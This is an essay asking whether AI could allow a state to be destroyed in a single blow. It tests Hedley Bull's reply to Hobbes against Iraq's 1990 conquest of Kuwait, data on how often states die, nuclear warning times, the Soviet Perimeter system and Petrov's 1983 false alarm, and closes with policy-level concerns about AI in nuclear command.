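# Can AI make the sudden destruction of a state possible?

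## The argument that a state cannot be destroyed in one blow

The domestic analogy infers how states fare without a world government from how individuals fare without a government. Its best-known source is the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), who in *Leviathan* (1651) compared kings to people who live with no common power over them. If the comparison is close enough, people's reasons for accepting a government are also reasons for states to accept a world government. An old reply is that Hobbes's argument depends on the fact that one blow can kill a person, even in their sleep, whereas no single blow can destroy a state. The philosophers and soldiers who developed this reply had marching armies in mind. Missiles can now cross oceans in about half an hour, and AI systems help to pick targets, fly drones and break into computer networks, so how much of the reply still holds is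 an open question.

### Hobbes's comparison

Hobbes argued that people would be in a state of war if nobody had the power to keep the rest in awe. He called this condition the state of nature. He used "war" to mean a period in which everyone knows that others are ready to fight, even if they aren't always fighting, much as bad weather means an inclination to rain over many days and may include some dry hours. Three motives keep people in this condition. They want the same goods, they distrust one another, and they want respect. In his lecture *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Hedley Bull (1981) treats distrust as the most important of these because it affects even people who want nothing beyond what they already have. Someone who waits for an attack may not survive it, so it makes sense to gather power early or strike first, and everyone else can reason the same way.

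In Hobbes's account, people distrust one another because they are roughly equal, in the sense that even the weakest is strong enough to kill the strongest, whether by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody can safely ignore the rest. Hobbes reminded his readers that they locked their doors at night even in a country with laws and armed officers. Without those laws and officers, a person has strong reason to submit to a sovereign, meaning a ruler or assembly with supreme power, in return for protection.

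Hobbes pointed to international politics as evidence that such a condition is real. He conceded that there may never have been a time when all individuals lived like this, but said that sovereigns always have. They build forts and station guns on their borders, send spies to their neighbours, and watch each other like gladiators with their weapons raised. Yet he thought the standoff between sovereigns does not bring the misery that individuals would suffer on their own, because sovereigns protect the industry of their subjects. A farmer behind a guarded frontier, for example, can plant a field and expect to harvest it.

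*Realist or utopian pacifist?* (Nikolakakis, 2024), a study of Rousseau that begins from Hobbes, gives three reasons why Hobbes could tolerate anarchy among states. First, states are not as weak as lone individuals and do not run the same risk of extinction. Second, the state protects its people from foreign violence as well as from one another. Third, a ruler who dragged them into a war of annihilation would lose their obedience. The second and third reasons depend heavily on the claim about extinction, because a state that could be destroyed overnight would protect its people poorly, and their obedience would matter little once the state was gone.

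### Four claims in one objection

Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, set out the objection in the second chapter of his main book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), and returned to it in the anniversary lecture, published in 1981. Hobbes had already granted that anarchy is less miserable for states than for people. Bull thought there was a more basic difference in their vulnerability, which is what makes anarchy unbearable for people. Anyone can suddenly kill a person who has no protection, but states have rarely faced a comparable danger, even in war. Bull's argument draws partly on two older writers and contains four claims, which are worth separating because a weapon may make one of them false while the others remain true.

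One reason is that a state can keep guard around the clock, because its sentries work in shifts. In his unfinished *Political Treatise* (Early Modern Texts edition), the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza agreed with Hobbes that two states stand to each other as two men do in the state of nature, except that a state can take effective precautions. A man on his own cannot, because he is "burdened daily with sleep, often with illness or grief", and eventually with old age. Spinoza thought organisation made this protection possible, but he did not present it as a guarantee. He adds that a commonwealth is its own master only so far as it can look after itself, and that it falls under another's control when it fears the other's power or needs the other's help to survive. A state that keeps a poor watch, or cannot act on what its sentries see, therefore has little advantage over a man on his own.

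A state's defence also does not depend on any one of its members. Bull credits this point to Spinoza too, though Spinoza's paragraph only implies it. Sleep, sickness and age afflict individual bodies, and an army has many, so when one soldier falls, another takes the post. The claim is weaker for commanders than for ordinary soldiers. *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* (Jaede, 2015) collects passages in which Hobbes expects an enemy to target the sovereign, including a remark in *The Elements of Law* that the enemy's stroke most commonly falls on the head. A state in which only one person can order the forces to fight has some of the frailty that Spinoza thought states lacked.

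The claim about time comes from the opening chapter of *On War* (1832), by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. He had argued that war, considered in the abstract, drives both sides to the utmost use of force, and he wanted to explain why real wars usually stop short of that. Part of his explanation is that a war never consists of a single blow. A country resists with its army, its territory (including its fortresses, rivers and inhabitants) and its allies, and it cannot use all of these at once. Allies in particular tend to join late. Both sides therefore know that even a badly lost opening battle leaves some means of resistance unused. If one blow did decide everything, Clausewitz reasoned, each side would have to put all it had into preparing for that blow, because neither could correct an omission afterwards. He allowed an exception, almost in passing, for a country so small that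 the first action of the war covers all of it.

Bull concluded from this that each pause between blows gives both sides a chance to think again. The victim can mobilise, call for help or offer terms, and the attacker can decide that the war is no longer worth fighting. Hobbes's individuals can't count on such pauses, which is a large part of why they strike first. Clausewitz's reasoning therefore implies that if the pauses disappeared, states would have the same motive to commit everything to a first strike.

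Clausewitz also held that the result of a war is never absolute, since the loser may regard defeat as "a passing evil that can be remedied" when political conditions change. Bull contrasted this with the finality of a killing, because a state may recover even after a catastrophe. Poland did, though slowly. Its neighbours divided up the last of its territory in 1795. C. E. Vaughan, introducing his translations of two essays by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in *Rousseau on War* (1917), listed it among the countries that had disappeared since Rousseau's time. Poland became a state again in November 1918, 123 years after the final partition, when everyone who had lived through the loss was dead.

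Together, the four claims support the premise that a state, unlike a person, cannot be destroyed by a single act so fast that there is no time to respond and so thoroughly that nothing can undo it. This can be called the no-sudden-death premise. Bull separately claims that states are unequally vulnerable, with an island less vulnerable than a country on a land frontier and a great power less vulnerable than a small one.

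Bull thought the premise might not always hold. In the lecture he wrote that war had posed no danger comparable to a fatal blow "at least until recently", and asked whether a nuclear war could now be the instantaneous blow that Clausewitz had ruled out, killing a whole people and leaving nothing to remedy. He left the question open, but noted that nuclear vulnerability had not pushed states towards a world government. In *The Anarchical Society* he had drawn the exception more widely, to include nuclear weapons and "other recent military technology". The wider wording is better because the four claims depend on how much notice a weapon gives, how quickly it works and whether the damage lasts, rather than on how it releases its energy. A technology with no warhead could therefore in principle fall under the exception.

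### What the death of a state would be

People mostly agree about when a person has died, but they disagree fundamentally about when a state has. The historian Noel Malcolm reports this difficulty in The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said*, as part of a refutation of Hobbes that he finds in standard textbooks. Hobbes's reasoning about individuals rests on death as the greatest of evils, which everyone has most reason to avoid. On this argument, a state has no clear equivalent. It can suffer terrible destruction and formally survive, or cease to exist because its citizens happily vote to merge with a neighbour. If that is right, nobody can say whether a state could die suddenly without first defining what its death would be.

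Malcolm rejects the refutation. He replies that Hobbes never meant a strict parallel between people and states, so pointing out differences between them does not disprove anything Hobbes wrote. In the state of nature, people constantly threaten each other's lives. Once they have a government, that threat drops away, and they have much less reason to menace the people of other states. Hobbes also gave the sovereign a wider task than survival, since he defined the people's safety to include the "contentments of life" that they could earn by lawful work. This is a convincing reading of Hobbes, but it does not answer Bull's objection, because it grants the difference that Bull insists on. It also attributes that difference to the protection a state gives its subjects. A weapon that could remove that protection overnight would threaten Hobbes's own reason for finding the anarchy of states bearable.

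Hobbes did in fact say when a state is dead. In a passage of *Leviathan* that Jaede quotes, a commonwealth is dissolved once an enemy has won a final victory, its own forces no longer keep the field, and its subjects get no further protection in return for their loyalty. Each of them may then look after himself as he thinks best, which includes submitting to the conqueror. Hobbes used the word death for this without embarrassment: rebellion was a sickness of the state, and foreign conquest a violent death. Jaede stresses that he did not mean the extermination of the inhabitants. A conqueror wants subjects, and most of the defeated can expect to keep their lives if they obey, so that a state can come apart and go back together under a new ruler. (Jaede also records what Hobbes wrote of Cromwell's war in Ireland, where the conqueror killed a great part of the population.)

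A state fails Hobbes's test on the day it stops protecting its subjects, whether the war took ten years or a morning. But *Leviathan* allows that conquest ends the subjects' duty to obey without extinguishing a monarch's right to rule, so someone abroad may still have a claim to return and rule.

Rousseau separated the life of the state even more sharply from the lives of its people. In *The State of War*, an essay written a few years before 1756 and first printed in 1896, he imagined someone cutting the social pact, the agreement that turns a crowd into a people, at a single stroke. This would kill the state without killing one person. It was a thought experiment, and the rest of his theory explains why it would be hard to carry out. As Nikolakakis reads him, the state lives to the extent that its members want it to exist and form a common will. Destroying an enemy state therefore means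 destroying its social contract, which need not involve killing its citizens. But a victor who has broken the old contract must still offer the defeated people a new one, and has not really won until they accept it.

Hobbes and Rousseau would disagree about whether a state survives when its country is occupied but the inhabitants still regard themselves as its citizens. By Hobbes's test the state is dissolved, because nobody is left to protect them, while by Rousseau's it may still be alive. The situation of a family in the occupied capital supports Hobbes, and the long record of governments in exile that returned home supports Rousseau. For Bull's objection, the most useful definition of state death is the end of a state as an independent political body. Like Hobbes's test, this definition depends on what has happened on the ground, and it leaves open whether the death can be reversed. The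 word "death" is therefore a little misleading, since dead states usually stay dead but, as Poland shows, sometimes return.

An attack on a country can have at least four outcomes that people loosely call its destruction. First, the country may lose its government because an enemy kills, captures or drives out its rulers. The state survives this if the courts, ministries and army carry on and someone lawfully takes the vacant office. Second, it may lose its independence because a foreign power annexes it or rules it through others. This is state death in the proper sense, even if hardly anyone has died. Third, public order may collapse, so that no authority can enforce the law or maintain supplies of food and electricity. The state still formally exists, with its borders and embassies, but its people get none of the protection by which Hobbes would have judged it. Spinoza was fairly hopeful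 about this condition. In the Early Modern Texts version of his argument, all men fear being alone, so they desire a civil order by nature and will never completely dissolve it. Fourth, the attack may physically destroy the people, which also ends the state and leaves nobody to rebuild it.

Only the last of these closely resembles killing a person. The others matter because they can lead to one another. The loss of a government may bring disorder, and disorder may invite an invasion that ends the state's independence. However, each step takes time and can fail if, for example, a deputy takes over, the police stay at their posts, or an ally sends troops. An attack can therefore remove a government in a minute without destroying the state that quickly, or at all.

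### Warning, attack and recovery

The word "sudden" covers three lengths of time. Warning time runs from the first usable sign of an attack to its first effects. Attack time runs from those first effects until the attack has done its main damage. Recovery time runs from the damage until the state regains whatever it lost, such as a government, a power supply or independence. If someone stabs a sleeping person to death, there is no warning time, the attack time is a few seconds, and the victim never recovers.

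The word "usable" is important in the first definition. Troops massing on a border are a usable sign only if someone sees them, believes they are there to attack and can do something about it. A sleepless guard is worth having only if the warning time is longer than the time a government needs to notice, decide and act. The pauses that Clausewitz and Bull rely on also depend on attack time, since they must last at least as long as it takes to reconsider. The claim that no one member is indispensable holds only if someone else can replace a lost commander or headquarters before the attack has run its course, so a slow succession that would be harmless in a long war can be fatal in a quick one.

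| Claim | Time on which it depends | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A state can keep guard without sleep | Warning time | The first effects arrive before anyone can notice, decide and act |
| Its defence does not depend on any one member | Recovery time of the command, set against attack time | The main damage comes before a successor takes over |
| War is a series of blows with time to reconsider | Attack time | The main damage comes before either side can make a fresh decision |
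| A defeated state can recover | Recovery time | The lost function never returns, or nobody is left to restore it |

These concerns are most pressing in nuclear war, where a first strike is the opening attack and a second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive it. A state with a reliable second strike can cope with very short warning because it can wait until after an attack to respond, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to strike. If an attack came anyway, this deterrent would not make it any slower or its damage any easier to repair.

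AI agents can also change these same intervals. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps with little or no human direction. An attacker who uses agents to find targets or break into networks may shorten the attack time, since the work no longer waits for people between steps. A defender can also use them to notice an attack sooner and restore what it has damaged. The speed of one side therefore proves little unless we also know what the other side can do in the same time.

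A true counterexample to the no-sudden-death premise would have to resemble the killing of a sleeping person. The state would have to die with too little warning to use, in an attack too short for anyone to reconsider, and never recover. An attack can fall well short of this standard and still weaken Bull's objection. A state that loses its independence in two days and regains it seven months later has not died as a person dies, but for those seven months its subjects have lost the protection that was supposed to make anarchy among states bearable.

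## Kuwait in 1990: a state conquered in days and restored

Kuwait lost its independence in two days and regained it seven months later. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990 with tanks, helicopters and about 88,000 soldiers, and AI had no part in the attack. The case is therefore a baseline that shows how close an army without AI can come to destroying a state in a single attack, and what other countries had to do to restore that state.

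### A warning that Kuwait could not use

Iraq came out of its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 with one of the world's largest armies and more than $80 billion of debt, about twice its annual economic output. President Saddam Hussein was afraid to send the soldiers home to a country that had no jobs for them. Neighbouring Kuwait was rich but had few troops, a contrast also drawn in the oral histories of American diplomats collected by ADST (2016). The two countries had quarrelled over loans, oil and land. Iraq had also long wanted the Kuwaiti island of Bubiyan, which commands access to Iraq's main port, as Murphy (1990) reported in The Washington Post.

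Saddam also acted partly out of fear. According to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), he believed that the United States was tempted to seize control of the Gulf now that the Cold War was ending, and that Iraq stood in its way. From December 1989 he also had intelligence reports that Israel was preparing a surprise attack, like the air raid that destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. This resembles the distrust that Hobbes described, except that Saddam attacked Kuwait rather than either of the countries he feared.

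A declassified US chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a Defense Department archive, dates the American intelligence warning of a possible invasion to 27 or 28 July, five or six days before the attack. Iraqi troops had already been gathering near the border when Iraq switched on its air-defence radars on 29 July.

Many officials discounted these signs because a threat was also a sensible way to bargain. Saddam wanted higher oil prices and relief from his debts, and an army on the border might get him both. On 27 July OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised its target price to $21 a barrel, so the pressure seemed to be working. Other Arab leaders told Washington that he was bluffing, and Iraqi and Kuwaiti delegates were still talking in Saudi Arabia on the eve of the invasion. The American ambassador, April Glaspie, met Saddam on 25 July. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* reports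 that she told him her government had "no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts" but was concerned about the build-up, and that he heard only the part that suited him. The build-up was already under way, so her words can't have caused it, but they may have removed one reason for him to stop.

Kuwait probably could not have saved itself by taking the danger more seriously. Foreign Exchanges judges that its forces, which were caught off guard, would have had little chance even if Iraq had told them it was coming. That is probably right, since the Iraqi force was about five times the size of Kuwait's. The warning was more useful in Washington, where five days were enough to issue an explicit threat to fight for Kuwait. Kuwait's friends therefore had five or six days of usable warning, while Kuwait itself had almost none. Spinoza's sleepless guard failed here because Kuwait was too weak to act on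 what its sentries saw.

### The conquest

The invasion began shortly after midnight and included an attempt at decapitation, an attack meant to defeat a state by killing or seizing its leaders or cutting them off from their forces. The attempt went badly. *Liberating Kuwait*, a US Marine Corps history, puts Iraq's losses at 40 helicopters or more. Kuwaiti aircraft and missiles probably shot down 20, and about 20 more flew into power lines or each other. The commandos who landed at the royal palace and elsewhere in the city failed to capture the emir, Sheikh Jaber al-Ahmad al-Sabah, or any politically important member of his family. One of his brothers died at the palace. The emir and his senior ministers escaped to Saudi Arabia and set up a government in exile in Taif.

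The failed raid made little difference to the invasion. According to the GulfLINK chronology, the Iraqis took the capital in "only a few hours". Murphy's newspaper that morning quoted a White House official who said the city had been overrun, though machine-gun and mortar fire continued around the palace. According to Foreign Exchanges, Iraq controlled the country within the first day, while Wikipedia's *Iraqi invasion of Kuwait* dates the fighting from 2 to 4 August. The attack time was a few hours for the capital and about two days for the country.

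The war between Iraq and Kuwait was very nearly a single blow. Kuwait was small enough to fall under Clausewitz's exception. Its army had no interior to retreat into and no second battle to prepare for. The government had time to flee, but not to mobilise, offer terms or wait for help.

Kuwait's case only partly supports Bull's claim that a state does not depend on any one member. The army would have lost whoever commanded it, but the escape of a few people mattered a great deal politically. Within hours Iraq declared that its troops had come to support Kuwaiti revolutionaries, and on 4 August it set up a provisional government to fit the story. If the commandos had captured the emir, Saddam could have pressed him to endorse the story. With the emir free to contradict it from Taif, almost nobody believed it, and Iraq soon gave it up and proclaimed the annexation of Kuwait on 8 August. By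 the end of the month Iraq had merged the north of Kuwait into its province of Basra and made the rest a new province.

### Who restored Kuwait

The United Nations Security Council declared the annexation "null and void" on 9 August, in Resolution 662. Iraqi troops stayed in Kuwait, but the resolution meant that other states still recognised the government in Taif as Kuwait's. Later that month the Council authorised a blockade. In November, according to Wikipedia, Resolution 678 gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave or face "all necessary means". An American-led coalition of some 37 countries began bombing in mid-January and freed Kuwait City at the end of February. The Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) gives seven months as the time from invasion to liberation, which is the recovery time for Kuwait's independence. The oil fields took longer to recover because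 the retreating Iraqis had set fire to hundreds of wells, and crews did not put out the last fires until November.

Over this longer period, the war looks much more like the war Clausewitz and Bull described. The allies joined late, as Clausewitz would have expected. More than five months passed between the conquest and the first coalition bombs, and Iraq could have reconsidered and withdrawn at any point. Kuwait's own army had already lost, so the pause helped Kuwait only because stronger countries used it to assemble their forces.

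Kuwait's exiled government and foreign investments helped to restore the state, though they would not have driven out the Iraqi army on their own. The government could lawfully ask for help, keep its embassies open and take over again when the Iraqis left. It had also invested much of its oil income abroad, where the invaders could not reach it. On the day of the invasion, President George Bush froze Kuwaiti as well as Iraqi assets in the United States, which prevented Saddam from taking the Kuwaiti assets there. The exiles could live on their foreign wealth, support Kuwaitis abroad and help to pay for the war.

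Foreign armies restored Kuwait, and their governments had reasons that went beyond Kuwait itself. Bush feared that Saddam would go on to dominate Saudi Arabia. The timing was also lucky. The Soviet Union could have vetoed Resolution 678 but voted for it. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, although it may have been within a year of assembling a crude one, and a coalition would have been much warier of attacking a nuclear-armed occupier. Kuwait's recovery supports Bull's claim that a defeated state can come back. But Kuwait came back because other states chose to restore it, so by Spinoza's test it was not its own master. A small country without oil, or with a more dangerous conqueror, could not have counted on being rescued.

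### How often states die, and how often they return

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studies what usually happens to conquered states, using data that begin in 1816. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Kuwait does not quite fit this definition, because Iraq controlled the country while Kuwait's exiled government in Taif continued to conduct foreign policy and conceded nothing.

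Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, reports that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, or a little over forty in all. About a quarter of all states in that period were violently destroyed. The world then had roughly a third as many states as it has now, so the risk for each was very roughly one in two hundred a year. By these figures, the danger that Bull thought rare was hardly remote, at least before 1945. However, the data count a country that collapsed after years of war the same as one that fell in a morning, so they are much better evidence of how often conquest happens and whether it lasts than of whether it is sudden.

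Fazal finds that about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back. Nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of a return. This is decent evidence for Bull's claim about recovery, since murdered people never return, though the other half of these states have not come back.

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were most at risk. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) argues that each rival fears the other will take the country between them and gain an advantage. Both might be better off leaving it alone, but neither can credibly promise to, so each has a reason to move first. Hobbes's argument about distrust applies here too, except that the victim is a third party that may have threatened nobody. Poland, between Prussia, Russia and Austria, is the classic case. Among the countries that European empires threatened,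 those that hosted the empires' embassies and consulates also survived more often than those that had only trade agreements with them. Kuwait in 1990 had embassies and a seat at the United Nations. It fits the buffer argument less well, because Iraq's quarrel was with Kuwait itself and not with a rival about to seize it.

### The norm against conquest

After 1945 states largely stopped annexing entire recognised states, though North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 is an exception. Fazal attributes most of this change to a norm, or shared standard of behaviour, against territorial conquest. Governments that had fought two world wars, largely over land, wrote the norm into the UN Charter, and the United States supported it. Powerful states still invaded others, but they usually replaced the government and left the borders unchanged. The liberation of Kuwait was the clearest enforcement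 of the norm.

Some scholars doubt how much of the decline in conquest the norm explains. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) separates political causes, such as the norm and American leadership, from technological and economic changes that have made land less important to wealth and power and war more expensive. If those changes explain most of the decline, conquest could stay rare even if the norm weakened.

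Douglas Lemke, another political scientist, challenges the finding. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter on the developing world, he finds that deaths fell after 1945 only among what he calls territorial contenders, groups that control territory without foreign recognition, such as the government of Somaliland. This is strange because the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. Lemke attributes the disagreement to his sample, since the earlier finding about the norm does not reappear when he leaves out the developed world. This may mean that the norm, or whatever else caused the decline, has mainly protected richer countries.

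The count of state deaths also depends on how a researcher defines a state and its death. Fazal had to revise the Correlates of War list, a standard register of states, before she could count deaths. By her definition, the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq were violent state deaths, even though both countries kept their borders. Lemke, in *How States Die*, includes the collapse of Somalia in 1991, although no foreign power took over its foreign policy. This fits Hobbes's view of the state, since Somalis had lost its protection. None of these choices is plainly wrong, but they make small differences in the death rate hard to interpret.

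Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the most serious test of the norm since Kuwait, because it threatened to absorb an entire country. Ukraine had at least as clear a warning as Kuwait, but its army, territory and population were large enough for the war to become a long series of attacks. Many countries sent weapons or imposed sanctions, but no coalition came to drive the invader out, as one had in Kuwait. Fazal notes that Russia is far stronger than Iraq ever was and has nuclear weapons. It also has a veto in the Security Council. In 2025 Fazal described the norm as crumbling in *Conquests Are Back*. She cited the world's minimal reaction to Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, and thought that Kuwait, between Iran and Saudi Arabia, might one day be in danger again. Four years into the war in Ukraine, CISSM's *The Price of Peace in Ukraine* argued that recognising a new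 border could serve Ukraine's interests.

So far the damage appears to be mostly at states' borders. In *Taking Territory* (2026), Dan Altman examines 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024 and finds that large conquests have become less common while small ones persist. The typical attacker now seizes a limited area and tries to avoid a war over it. Schultz estimates that 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring states either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Small seizures rarely destroy a state. The greater worry for Bull's argument is that a country conquered as quickly as Kuwait might now wait much longer for rescue, or never be rescued.

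### The Baltic states and the Afghan republic

In June 1940 the Soviet Union, which already had military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, gave their governments ultimatums with only hours to reply. Its troops occupied all three countries within days, and it annexed them in August. The occupation was about as fast as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, with hardly any fighting. The United States refused to recognise the annexation and let Baltic diplomats stay in Washington. Fazal adds that President Franklin Roosevelt was willing to delay an alliance with Moscow over the issue. But no country was going to fight the Soviet Union for the Baltic states, and they regained independence only in 1991, as it was collapsing.

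The three Baltic countries took 51 years to regain their independence, so a person who was 20 at the annexation was 71 at the restoration. Non-recognition of the annexation allowed them to say that they were resuming their independence, not founding new states. But this legal claim did not give the people living there a government that could protect them in the meantime. Mälksoo's *Illegal Annexation and State Continuity* examines whether a state can remain the same state through half a century of illegal rule.

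The Afghan republic fell about as quickly in August 2021, but with much more warning. The Taliban had been gaining ground for months, and American forces were leaving on an announced schedule. The insurgents captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August, the day President Ashraf Ghani fled. The republic has not returned, but the Afghan state survived, since no foreign power annexed the country or took over its foreign policy, and its borders did not move.

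Ghani escaped abroad, as the emir of Kuwait had, and the United States again froze assets, this time Afghanistan's, including about $7 billion of central bank reserves. But the new rulers were Afghans who held the whole country, and no outside power was willing to go to war to remove them.

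## Nuclear missiles: minutes of warning and automated retaliation

Iraq took about two days to conquer Kuwait, but a missile launched from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour. A large salvo would do most of its damage without any soldiers crossing a border. The premise that states do not die suddenly was therefore in doubt long before AI, which can only increase or reduce a danger that already exists.

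### From detection to decision

The Japan Times' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move* (2017) describes a scenario similar to killing someone in their sleep. At 3 a.m., an officer wakes the US president and reports that Russia has launched 100 land-based missiles, which will arrive in 30 minutes or less. Bruce Blair, a disarmament specialist at Princeton and former launch officer, said the president would have at most ten of those minutes to decide whether to fire America's own land-based missiles.

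The other steps take up the rest of the time. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines about a minute after launch. Crews in early-warning centres then take a few minutes to work out whether the signal is real, partly by checking it against ground radars, which can't see the missiles until they rise above the horizon. Senior commanders call the president and explain the options. According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, this briefing could last less than a minute. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) also says the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Once the order is out, crews need about two minutes to launch a land-based missile and about twelve to launch one from a submarine, according to NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*.

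These figures are for an attack from the other side of the world. A missile from a submarine off the American coast could hit Washington in roughly 10 to 15 minutes, possibly before the president had decided how to respond. Missiles fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan take only a few minutes.

The time pressure comes mainly from the option to launch on warning, or fire in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. America's land-based missiles stand in silos whose positions Russia knows, so an attack could destroy any not launched within the half-hour. A president can always decline to fire them. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly because it complicates an enemy's planning. They accept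 that a rushed decision carries a greater risk of miscalculation.

*Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch, since most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, where a missile attack can't reach them. The Congressional Research Service has also reported outside analysts' argument that a president who couldn't launch quickly would have to wait for better information. The case against launching quickly seems stronger while the submarines are safe, because missiles in silos then add little to a retaliation that could happen anyway.

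### What a large attack would destroy

A large nuclear attack comes closer than anything else to the single blow that Clausewitz ruled out. If the attacker fires everything at once, the first and last warheads may land within an hour of each other, and nobody can call them back. The victim may have enough warning to make a decision, but it can decide little except whether to retaliate, since no country has defences that could stop hundreds of warheads.

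In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that a large Soviet attack on military and economic targets could kill 70 to 160 million of about 220 million Americans. A state that suddenly lost that many people and much of its industry would fail Hobbes's test for years, perhaps permanently.

Only a large attack contradicts both the claim that war is a series of blows and the claim that a defeated state can recover. Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but Japan survived as a country and regained its independence in 1952, after less than seven years of occupation. A more measured attack might also leave a president more time to assess the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service.

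Even then, the victim could retaliate. Submarines at sea would survive the attack, and their crews could destroy the attacker's cities hours or days later. Because this second strike is reliable, a government can wait to find out whether a warning is true.

### Keeping guard without sleep

Like Spinoza's sentries, who worked in shifts, the nuclear powers have arranged for someone to be ready to respond at all times. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. From 1961 to 1990 the United States kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could direct the nuclear forces if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower also gave some senior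 commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach him.

All of these measures guard against decapitation, an attack on the national leadership, which Chambers and colleagues consider the most worrying threat to decision time. Hobbes likewise expected an enemy to strike at the head. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, explains American nuclear command with the "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. Delegating the power to give that order to more people makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

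The Soviet Union went furthest with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Soviet veterans, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on nuclear communications, and from Blair, who described the system publicly in 1993.

In their account, the leadership could switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If contact with the General Staff then failed, and sensors detected the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket sent a launch order to an intercontinental missile.

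The role of the officers in the bunker is the hardest part to confirm. Yarynich said that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, though some other accounts describe a smaller human role. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not disclosed how the current version works.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty war less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning was true. If Yarynich was right, partial automation gave people more time to think. This depends on the sensors and the loss-of-contact test working correctly in a crisis, which nobody has been able to try.

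### The false alarm of 1983

Perimeter was not yet in service when the Soviet warning system produced its most famous false alarm, on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The computer indicated a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

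He reported a false alarm. His training had led him to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later put the odds that he was right at about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

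It is easy to exaggerate what Petrov prevented, because he had no power to launch anything and Russia has since said that no decision to retaliate could have rested on a single source of information. But if he had confirmed the attack, a sick and suspicious Soviet leader would have had only minutes to find out that the warning was false. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States also received false warnings several times during the Cold War.

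These mistakes show a weakness in Spinoza's comparison. A state that watches constantly and is ready to fire within minutes can start a war over an attack that never happened. Constant guard therefore protects a state only if someone can recognise a false alarm in time.

### What AI could change in the decision

The American military wants AI to speed up this process. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in a 2025 statement that Hays quotes that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while leaving authority with people. One likely use is fusion, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sources into a single picture. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that Russia and China are also pursuing AI for nuclear command.

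One can reasonably argue that this would give leaders more time. Chambers and colleagues point out that the earlier a government accurately identifies a threat, the longer it has to consult and weigh its options. They recommend better warning before a launch, better assessment of damage after a strike, and clearer ways to present information to a president. AI could plausibly help with all three. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees benefits in using AI for planning, for maintenance, and to strengthen human oversight, provided that governments put avoiding catastrophe first.

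After a launch, AI could add only a few minutes to the time leaders have to decide, because it can't slow the missiles down. If, for example, crews need five minutes to assess a warning and AI cuts this to one, the president might have fourteen minutes instead of ten. Signs of preparation, such as submarines leaving port in unusual numbers, could give hours or days of warning, but they are much more ambiguous than a launch, so a system that looks for them will probably raise more false alarms. If a government responds to a false alarm by putting its own forces on alert, its rival may think it is preparing to attack.

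Kimball expects AI to shorten the time for human judgement. Commanders under pressure may receive a list of responses from an algorithm and never consider any others. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) raises the same concern about shortened response times and adds that AI systems may malfunction, produce false information or be compromised by intruders.

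Petrov's case shows how combining sensor data could go wrong. One of his best reasons for doubt was that he could see the satellites and the radars disagreed. A system that merged the two into a single score might have hidden that disagreement, and an officer who had only the score would have found it harder to overrule. AI systems also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so their developers must rely on exercises, simulations and missile tests. A system trained this way may work well on everything its designers imagined and still mistake something like sunlight on a cloud for a missile launch.

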